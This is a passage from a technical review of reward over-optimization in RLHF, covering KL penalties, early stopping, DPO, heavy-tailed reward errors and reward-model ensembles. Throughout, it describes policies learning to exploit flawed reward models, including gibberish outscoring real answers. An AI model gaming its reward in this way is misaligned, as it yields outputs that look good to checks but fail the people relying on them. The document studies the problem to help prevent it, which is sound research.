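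| | Best-of-n, α = 0.6, β = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.6, β = 0.2 | PPO, α = 0.6, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | 3 | 7.4 | 20.1 |
| KL divergence at the peak (nats) | 9 | 55 | 403 |
| Gold score at the peak | 0.90 | 1.48 | 3.01 |
| KL divergence at which the gold score is back to zero (nats) | 36 | 403 | 2,981 |

The two PPO columns show that the peak is sensitive to $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ by a quarter doubles the peak score, and the peak occurs at more than seven times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that a single value of $\alpha$ fitted the PPO runs for every size of reward model, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the reward models grew. A developer who switches to a larger reward model should therefore be able to train much further before quality declines.

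The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, or 6 nats, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples. The PPO formula is less reliable near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, but training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

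Policy size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This comparison covers only two policy sizes.

Gao and colleagues also considered whether random noise in the proxy could explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score $s$, the average gold score is then

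$$s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, half of any rise in the proxy score is real, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. The measured gold scores did fall, which the researchers attributed mainly to the proxy becoming unreliable on text unlike its training data. The KL penalty is meant to address this problem.

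### What the penalty changed

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several KL penalty weights. At a given KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty only made runs level off at a lower divergence.

At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty scored higher on the proxy than policies trained without it, but no higher on the gold model. A developer who judged progress by the proxy would therefore be more misled with the penalty than without it.

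This is the strongest evidence that the penalty works like early stopping, but it comes from one pair of models, and the researchers' warning about PPO's settings applies to it in particular.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar test with newer models. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which scored responses from 0 to 9. A 14-billion-parameter judge learned to predict those scores, and GRPO trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against the judge. The researchers trained five policies, with KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five showed similar reward hacking when the gold model scored them, so the penalty didn't even have the effect of stopping training early.

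The penalty weights may have been too small. GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt to a standard deviation of 1. If the scores are normally distributed, a weight of 0.1 would then put the optimum about 50 nats from the starting model, by the formula given under the first view. The result is good evidence that weights in the usual range can fail, but a much stronger penalty might have helped.

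Several experiments described earlier seem to favor the penalty. In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF test, for example, policies trained with the best KL weight had much higher gold scores than policies trained without a penalty. But the unpenalized policies ended with scores far below the starting model's, so they had probably trained well past their peak. Stopping them earlier might have produced scores similar to those of the penalized policies.

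Ackermann and colleagues tested resetting the reference model and found that longer intervals between resets gave a better trade-off between KL divergence and gold reward. This is the clearest sign that a KL penalty can change that trade-off, but it supports a penalty with reference resets more than it supports the ordinary one.

### The same rise and fall without a reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on human comparisons, with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the formula for the penalized optimum and solves it for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{start}}) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss removes $Z$, because both responses answer the same prompt:

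$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is again the penalty weight. The policy doubles as its own reward model, and the KL penalty is part of the loss.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on Reddit summaries. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven penalty weights each, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased.

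Many runs with a weak penalty did best after a quarter of the training data, then got worse as the policy kept moving away from the starting model. Adding the penalty to the loss therefore did not remove the need to choose when to stop training.

IPO was less prone to this decline and usually stayed closer to the starting model at the same penalty weight. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, so training always pushes to widen it. IPO instead uses a squared error that is smallest at a fixed gap. Two methods derived from the same penalized objective can therefore differ in how well they enforce the penalty.

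Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but do not single out one equation for it.

Model size mattered much more here than in the PPO experiments. The 1-billion-parameter models began to over-optimize almost immediately, while the largest were more resistant, probably because a larger policy is also a larger reward model in these methods. Rafailov and colleagues also found that the smaller models relied more on length, a simple feature of the data that is easy to exploit.

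### How much reward a nat can buy

The equivalence between KL penalties and stopping points assumes that training gains as much proxy reward as possible at each KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived an exact formula for that maximum, which can be used to measure how far real training falls short of it.

For the optimum $\pi^*$ under a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the log-ratio $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{start}})$ equals $r/\lambda - \log Z$. Averaging this over the optimum's responses gives one KL divergence, and averaging it over the starting model's responses gives minus the other. Subtracting the second average from the first removes $\log Z$:

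$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}}[r] = \lambda\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{start}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{start}}\,\|\,\pi^*)\big)$$

In the three-response example, a weight of 0.625 gives divergences of 0.45 and 0.35 nats. Their sum times 0.625 is 0.50, which matches the rise in proxy reward from 0.30 to 0.80. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the two divergences are equal and the largest possible gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

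A developer can estimate this limit before training by drawing responses from the starting model and weighting each by $e^{r/\lambda}$. Fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, although small penalty weights needed more.

The researchers compared the limit with actual training on two tasks: summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and giving safe responses with a 7-billion-parameter one. Best-of-n stayed close to the limit with up to 10,000 samples. PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short, even though the researchers searched widely for good settings and plotted the best run of each. They suggest that the training methods may use too few samples per prompt or poorly calibrated rewards.

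Real training therefore doesn't follow the ideal path, so a penalty could in principle improve on early stopping. But this comparison uses the proxy reward, which training optimizes, not the true reward. In the PPO experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty raised the proxy reward gained per nat of KL divergence but not the gold reward, which stood in for the true reward.

Best-of-n both improves the gold score and over-optimizes at a much lower KL divergence than PPO, so a KL limit that suits one method may be far too loose or too tight for another. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO eventually reached a higher gold score.

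### Choosing where to stop

If the KL penalty only stops training early, setting its weight is an indirect way of choosing when to stop. Two theoretical papers try to find that stopping point without measuring the true reward during training.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem geometrically. They represent each policy by its occupancy measure, which is how often it takes each action in each state. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Training first moves the policy straight in the proxy reward's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it must turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

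The experiments used small simulated environments, including grids and trees, with many pairs of proxy and true rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the proxy increased.

The stopping rule requires an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times its largest possible value. With $\theta$ at 30°, the threshold is half the maximum. The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because the rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle could begin to fall.

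On a given path, a penalty proportional to distance would end training at the same point as early stopping, because both stop the policy once its gain per unit of distance falls below a fixed rate. But Karwowski and colleagues also prove that a different penalty finds the policy with the best worst case among all policies, not just those on the training path. It penalizes only the part of a policy's behavior that contributes nothing to the proxy reward. A well-designed penalty can therefore beat early stopping in theory, but a KL penalty does not single out that part of the behavior.

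Their geometry also does not account for how rare a response is under the starting model. In the three-response example, the proxy and true rewards point 131° apart, so moving straight in the proxy's direction would lower the true reward from the first step. Updates that limit KL divergence instead raise the true reward from 0.30 to 0.59 before it falls, because the exploiting response starts with such a low probability.

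Aouad and colleagues (September 2026) ask how the permitted KL divergence should depend on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, the true reward can rise by at most

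$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The formula combines two limits. A policy within $K$ nats of the starting model can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ responses, so it can't help a policy do better than the best relevant response among them. The permitted divergence should therefore grow roughly as $\log(pM)$.

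If $pM$ is 1,000, this gives a useful range of 6.9 nats and an achievable gain of about 3.7 standard deviations. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises these to 9.2 nats and about 4.3 standard deviations, an increase of only 2.3 nats in the range and about 15% in the gain.

To test the formula, the researchers trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons that their 70-billion-parameter gold model had labeled. The best gold score reached with best-of-n grew as predicted. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. $\log M$ explained 99.0%, but it fitted the larger proxies significantly worse.

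These results don't yet give developers a KL limit to use with PPO. The probability $p$ is an abstraction that nobody measures, and the experiments used best-of-n and reweighted samples instead of training a policy. They also tested how high the peak was, not the KL divergence at which it occurred. In the theoretical construction, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, so the true reward levels off beyond the limit but doesn't fall. When true reward does fall, the cause must be a reward model that is worse than this ideal.

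### Training without the penalty

Many developers have stopped using the KL penalty when a program can check the answers. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes an influential system for training models to reason at length. It explains that RLHF is meant to change a model's behavior without moving it far from its starting point. A model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from that point, so "this restriction is not necessary".

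To avoid reward hacking, the team also used a rule instead of a learned reward model, giving each answer +1 if it was correct and −1 otherwise. They rewrote 17,000 mathematics problems so that every answer was an integer, which made the check more reliable. Their 32-billion-parameter model reached 50% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47% for an earlier DeepSeek model trained from the same starting model for twice as many steps. The paper reports the effects of five other changes but not of removing the KL penalty, so it is unclear how much the removal contributed.

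Wang and colleagues cite a second 2025 project, by Hu and colleagues, in which ordinary PPO with rule-based rewards improved reasoning without a KL penalty.

Dropping the KL penalty also saves memory, because the penalty requires a second copy of the model to serve as the reference. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, removed the penalty because the two graphics processors used for training couldn't hold both copies. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out by default, even when training against learned judges, because they had seen no benefit from it.

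Removing the KL penalty can make a model worse at tasks it isn't being trained on. *APO* (2025) compares training with and without the penalty for a model that reasons about images. Without it, the model learned faster and did better for most of the run on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics problems, but its performance later began to fall. It also did consistently worse on general benchmarks. The penalty preserved abilities that the reward didn't measure, though stopping the unpenalized run earlier might also have preserved them.

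Successful training without a KL penalty on accurate rule-based rewards is weak evidence that RLHF doesn't need one. With accurate rewards, the true reward may keep rising at KL divergences where a learned reward model would have failed, so a penalty that works like early stopping would only end useful training too soon.

### A penalty that preserves mistakes

Automated checks can also be wrong, and a KL penalty can then preserve a model's errors. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this in a task small enough to calculate the probability of every response exactly. A network with about 100,000 parameters learned 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the check accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

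In the idealized optimum, correct and incorrect answers with the same reward keep their relative frequencies, as Moya and colleagues also showed. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong, so the formula predicts 13% afterwards. The actual results depended on how many problems shared the error:

- When each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem, the wrong share fell to 2.5% and the model answered 97% of problems correctly.
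- When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the wrong share averaged 16% and accuracy was 84%. Results varied widely, with wrong shares between 2% and 56% across ten runs.

The difference comes from shared parameters. Suppose the check accepts "57" for one problem and rejects it for the other 63. Each rejection lowers the probability of "57" for that problem and, because all the problems share the same weights, tends to lower it for the problem where "57" is accepted. When the check accepts "57" for every problem, there are no rejections to lower its probability. Giving each problem its own copy of the network removed the effect, which confirmed this explanation.

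Li and colleagues then added a KL penalty in the case where each error was accepted for only one problem. At a weight of 0.3, the share of wrong answers stayed where it had started and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty kept the policy close to the idealized optimum, which prevented training on the other problems from correcting the error. They conclude that a penalty helps only if the starting model's mix of right and wrong answers is better than the mix training would reach.

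This penalty may have done worse than early stopping. An unpenalized run stopped at 82% accuracy would probably have already lost some of its wrong answers, but the researchers didn't compare the two. The task is tiny, and the direction of the effect depended on the learning rate. At the two highest rates tested, training made even the errors accepted for a single problem more common.

Correcting the check can avoid this trade-off if developers correct the right errors. In another test, the check accepted one wrong answer shared by all the problems and another that was different for each problem. Making the check reject the shared answer left the model with 98.7% accuracy, compared with 90.9% when it rejected the separate ones, although both repairs fixed the same number of errors. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

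### The comparison that would settle it

A decisive experiment would train policies from the same starting model against the same flawed reward, using different KL penalty weights. The weights would range from zero to a value large enough to stop the policy before its true reward peaks. Each weight would need several random seeds and separate tuning of other settings, including the learning rate and clipping range. Otherwise, a difference between weights might only reflect settings that suited one of them.

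The researchers would save frequent checkpoints and compare true reward at equal KL divergence, as well as the best true reward each run reached. If the penalized checkpoints lay on the unpenalized curve, developers could replace the penalty with early stopping and free the memory used by the reference model. If they lay above it, that would provide the missing evidence that the penalty does more than stop training early. Comparing the runs on general benchmarks would show whether the penalty protects other abilities better than early stopping does.

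Math problems scored by a fallible judge would suit this test, because their known answers provide a true reward without a gold model. When Ackermann and colleagues trained their larger model this way, it ended far more accurate with a KL penalty than without one. But the model trained without the penalty ended less accurate than it started, so an earlier checkpoint must have been better than the final one. Comparing its best checkpoint with the penalized model would give a first indication of what the penalty adds beyond early stopping.

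## Can a model exploit its reward while staying close to the start?

A limit on KL divergence from the starting model, whether set by a penalty or by early stopping, prevents reward hacking only if the policy can't reach large reward errors within it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that no limit is tight enough for one class of errors, because the proxy reward can rise without bound while the KL divergence shrinks to zero. The reward models that researchers have measured don't seem to have errors of this class on ordinary text. But a policy can also exploit less extreme errors, sometimes within a few nats of the starting model.

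### Light and heavy tails

The class depends on how quickly probabilities shrink for extreme values, which statisticians call the tail of a distribution. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

$$e^{at}\,P(X > t) \to \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0$$

A standard normal variable, which has a light tail, exceeds 10 about once in $10^{23}$ samples. A Student t variable with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail, exceeds 10 about once in 940 samples and 100 about once in 900,000.

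The distribution here is of the reward model's scores, or its errors, on the starting model's responses. A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so strictly speaking their scores can't have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues count a tail as heavy in practice if the scores get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well.

### Unlimited proxy reward for almost no divergence

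The proof constructs the exploiting policy directly. Shift the scores so that the starting model averages zero, and pick a high score $t$. Then raise the total probability of all responses scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, and scale down the rest to make room. The favored responses score at least $t$ and occur with probability $c/t$, so they add at least $c$ to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

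$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(r > t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ rises. The gain stays at $c$, which can be any number.

The table applies this to a single rare response. The policy gives this response, which has score $s$, once in every $s$ samples, so it always adds about one point to the average score. The columns differ in how rare the response was under the starting model.

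| Score $s$ | KL (nats) if it started at $s^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | KL if it started at $e^{-s}$ (light tail) | KL if it started at $e^{-s^2/2}$ (lighter tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.0017 | 1.00 | 5,000 |

In the heavy-tailed column, the score grows faster than the KL divergence needed to produce the response at a given rate, so the policy can increase its gain while moving closer to the starting model. If the policy gives a response with score $s$ once in $\sqrt{s}$ samples, a score of 10,000 raises the average by 100 points with a divergence of 0.22 nats, and a score of 100 million raises it by 10,000 points with a divergence of 0.0045 nats.

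A language model can exploit its reward while staying close to its starting policy even though it chooses tokens one at a time. The score depends only on the finished text, and the next-token probabilities can be set to produce any desired distribution over responses. Raising the penalty weight doesn't prevent this, because the gain in reward is unlimited while the divergence is tiny, so the penalized objective has no maximum at any weight.

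Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not that the model does great harm. A policy this close to its starting model gives almost the same responses, and the exploit appears in perhaps one in 10,000. Its average true reward therefore hardly changes if that reward is bounded (by Pinsker's inequality) or has a light tail (by a theorem of Kwa and colleagues).

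The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training would find them. PPO would first have to sample the response, and a response with an initial probability of one in a trillion is unlikely to appear in a million episodes. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, which might still bring real improvement. They worry more about systems that hold the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did with a controller. Under a fixed limit, a policy can make its exploits more extreme only by making them rarer or by giving up quality in other responses. Once the exploits supply most of the proxy reward, that loss of quality matters less to the total proxy reward. This argument is informal, and they did not test it by training a model.

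### When the error is harmless

The outcome can be the opposite when errors are light-tailed. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward $V$ plus an independent error $X$. Kwa and colleagues prove that if $V$ and $X$ both have light tails and $V$ has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true reward grows without bound as the penalty weight goes to zero.

This happens because the penalized optimum multiplies each response's probability by $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$, which is $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$. Since the true reward $V$ and the error $X$ are independent, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of $V$, and the policy reaches the same true reward as if it had trained on $V$ alone. If $V$ is normal with a standard deviation of 1, its average rises from 0 to $1/\beta$, which is 2 at a penalty weight of 0.5 and 10 at a weight of 0.1, however large the normal error is. The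 error does make the policy move further from its starting point to reach that average.

The contrast doesn't depend on KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also consider a policy that draws responses from the starting model and keeps only those scoring above a threshold. If $V$ and $X$ are independent standard normals, a response scoring 10 has an average true reward of 5. If the error instead follows the Student t-distribution above, responses scoring at least 10 have an average true reward of only about 0.3, and those scoring at least 100 about 0.03, because such high scores are more likely to come from a very large error than from high quality.

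Independence is a strong assumption, and the three-response example violates it. Its scores are bounded, so their tail is as light as possible, yet the policy learns the exploit because the one overrated response is also the worst. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of quality, and that obvious ways to weaken the assumption fail. In their counterexample, $V$ is a standard normal. Responses with $V$ between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored perfectly. The error averages zero at every level of quality. But a score of 10 requires either quality ten standard deviations above average or a mediocre response with an error of at least 9, which is 4.5 of the error's standard deviations, and the second is far more likely. However high the threshold, the average true reward therefore levels off. (They give the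 limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, because the best of the mediocre responses need slightly smaller errors.)

They suggest that dependence also explains the results of Gao and colleagues, whose gold scores fell even though open reward models appear to have light tails. Alternatively, they say, a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

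### What measurements have found

Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They could observe only the scores, but a light tail in the scores suggests a light tail in the errors. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores again looked roughly normal. The test on Llama's texts is the most relevant, since RLHF starts from a language model and not from random tokens.

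Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also ran an automated search for inputs that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring input they found was very unlikely under the Llama model, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this input 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 points of reward. With the same divergence, a policy could produce only responses that rank in the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own, which would gain far more reward.

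By the same arithmetic, a response with a starting probability of $q$ adds at most $\log(1/q)$ nats of KL divergence per unit of probability that the policy gives it. As a rough rule, adopting the response therefore raises the penalized reward if its advantage in score exceeds $\beta\log(1/q)$. The input from the search gains about 0.002 points per nat, so adopting it would raise the penalized reward only at penalty weights below about 0.002. The exploiting response in the three-response example gains 3 points for 6.9 nats, or 0.43 points per nat. With a heavy tail, this ratio has no upper limit.

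Later measurements on ordinary text also suggest that reward scores have light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a highly ranked open reward model, on AIME problems. In nine further cases, chosen to check the paper's first two, the top fifth of the scores closely fitted a normal curve, although the rest of each distribution was skewed or had several peaks.

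But sampling covers only the near part of the tail. The rarest of 16,000 samples is typically a one-in-16,000 response, or about 10 nats, while the over-optimized policy of Stiennon and colleagues was about 250 nats from its starting model. Stronger searches do find very high scores. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers at least 97.6% of the time on a top-ranked reward model. But high scores alone don't establish a heavy tail, because such text may also be extremely unlikely under the starting model.

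Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, used a toxicity classifier to show that estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. The tail index is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a heavier one. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The classifier's scale also produced misleading estimates. On scores between 0 and 1, the estimated index for four models was between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds and used a higher threshold, it was between −0.18 and 0. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit the standard tail model or check whether their estimates were stable across thresholds. Their finding of light tails is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

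Optimization may make the upper tail of the reward scores heavier. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a KL penalty to exploit a Skywork reward model, without requiring readable text. The policy's scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution's, and a second reward model's scores rose and then fell. However, these scores were for the trained policy's outputs, while the theorem concerns scores for the starting model's outputs.

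The same team tried replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family that penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. The order-2 version, $\log(1+\chi^2)$, is closely related to the chi-squared penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues. In the heavy-tailed column of the table above, order-2 Rényi divergence rises from 2.4 nats in the first row to 9.2 in the last, while KL divergence falls almost to zero. When the team artificially stretched a reward model's scores to create heavy tails, the gold score collapsed under a KL penalty but levelled off under a Rényi penalty. But both penalties had the same weight, and Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence, so the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty. A weaker Rényi penalty or a stronger KL penalty might have narrowed the gap.

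### Exploitation with light tails

Light tails don't prevent exploitation if bad responses have more variable scores than good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six recent reward models to score 10,000 responses to each of many mathematics and programming problems (*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*). Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong ones often had a larger variance.

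With few samples, the higher average decides which response wins in best-of-n. With many samples, the larger spread decides. If both kinds of score are normal, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$, the best wrong response catches up with the best correct one after roughly $n^\star$ samples, where

$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

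Suppose correct responses score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with standard deviations of 1 for correct responses and 1.25 for wrong ones. Then $n^\star$ is about 3,000 samples, or 7 nats. If the standard deviation for wrong responses is 1.4 instead, $n^\star$ falls to about 23 samples, or 2.2 nats.

The formula for the penalized optimum gives a similar result for RLHF. The table uses the first pair of standard deviations and a starting model that is right half the time.

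| KL penalty weight | Share of correct responses | KL from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 0 |
| 0.56 | 71% | 1.9 |
| 0.28 | 50% | 8.1 |
| 0.20 | 12% | 19 |

All the benefit is gone by 8 nats, even though both distributions are normal. The reward model would also look good on an ordinary test, since it ranks a random correct response above a random wrong one 73% of the time.

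*Whether or Where?* (2026) gives a general order for explaining an extreme score, with the heaviest tail first, then the largest spread, and only then the true reward. The measurements by Kwa and colleagues cover only the first of these. Yano and colleagues studied tasks with right and wrong answers, so we don't yet know how often bad responses have the larger spread in general conversation.

### From errors in the score to losses in true reward

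For rewards without a heavy tail, Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact formula for what training on a proxy does to the true reward. The optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by a weight $w(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, and these weights average 1 under the starting model. The change in the average true reward $R$ is therefore the average of $wR$ minus the average of $R$, which is a covariance:

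$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}}[R] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}}\left(R,\ \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right)$$

| Three-response example | Weight at β = 0.625 | Weight at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.43 | 0.006 |
| Good | 2.15 | 0.30 |
| Exploiting | 52.8 | 905 |
| Covariance with true reward | +0.29 | −1.11 |

At the lower penalty weight, a response that the starting model gives once in a thousand samples determines the result. A developer with a trusted measure of quality could use the formula to compare reward models before training, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose. But an estimate from 1,000 samples would miss the exploiting response more than a third of the time and would then predict an improvement at both weights.

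They also bound the difference in true reward between the policy that is optimal for the proxy and the one that is optimal for the true reward:

$$\text{difference} \;\le\; \frac{e^{2B/\beta}}{\beta}\;\mathrm{sd}(R)\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}}\big[(r-R)^2\big]}$$

Here $B$ is the largest absolute value that either reward takes. The bound grows in proportion to the typical error on the starting model's responses, but exponentially in $B$ divided by the penalty weight. In the example, the bound on the difference is 0.011 at a penalty weight of 10 and about six billion at a weight of 0.25, although the true reward spans only two points. The bound therefore guarantees little at the weights where exploitation happens.

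These formulas apply only if $Z$, the starting model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, is finite. It is always finite for bounded or normally distributed rewards. If the reward has an exponential tail, $Z$ is finite only when the penalty weight is large enough. If the tail is heavy, $Z$ is infinite at every weight and no optimal policy exists, as in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues. Bounding the reward keeps $Z$ finite, but the exponential in the bound can still be very large.

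Low error on the starting model's responses therefore guarantees little about the trained policy. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses a bound that shows how quickly this guarantee weakens. The average error under a new policy can be as large as the root-mean-square error under the starting model times $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. In the three-response example, the error under the starting model is 0.126, and by update 80 the multiplier is about 29. The bound is then 3.62, almost exactly the actual average error.

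Even a reward model that fits its comparisons perfectly may not prevent reward hacking. Monteiro Paes and colleagues imagine a dataset in which people compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding $M$ points to the reward of every helpful answer and subtracting $M$ from that of every refusal doesn't change the difference within any compared pair, so the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same. But it multiplies the optimal policy's odds of giving a helpful answer rather than a refusal by $e^{2M/\beta}$. With $M = 1$ and a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of nearly 500 million, so the policy would almost never refuse, whatever the request.

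They recommend labels that record how strongly people prefer an answer. If people still compared answers only within the same separate groups, these labels would not determine the offset. Comparing helpful answers directly with refusals would help determine it.

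## Do different reward models make the same mistakes?

An ensemble of reward models protects against an error only if some of its members don't make it. Separately trained reward models make different mistakes, and averaging their scores usually gives a better policy than using one model. But they also share many mistakes, and the policy still learns to exploit those.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

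In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much pretraining and fine-tuning each contribute to differences between reward models. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in random seed, which set the initial weights and which part of a web corpus each model read. They then fine-tuned each model five times, again varying only the seed. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully to users, and summarizing news articles accurately.

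The 25 reward models performed about equally well on held-out data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more once the team optimized against them. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average summary. Other models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network scored that choice 1.96 points above average, and models with different pretraining scored it 1.68 points above. Two models with the same pretraining picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models with different pretraining.

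Fine-tuning mostly changes how a network weighs features it already has, so two reward models built on the same pretrained network probably tend to misjudge an unusual response in the same way.

The team built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. In best-of-64 sampling with the largest models, summaries chosen by an ensemble's mean score beat the starting policy's summaries 90.0% of the time when the models differed in pretraining and 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning. Summaries chosen by a single model won 85.3% of the time.

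They also trained policies with PPO and scored the results with a larger T5 reward model. The table shows these scores for Reddit summaries under the mean rule.

| Reward models used in training | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.03 | KL weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770M, single | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770M, different fine-tuning | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 770M, different pretraining | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
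| 220M, single | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
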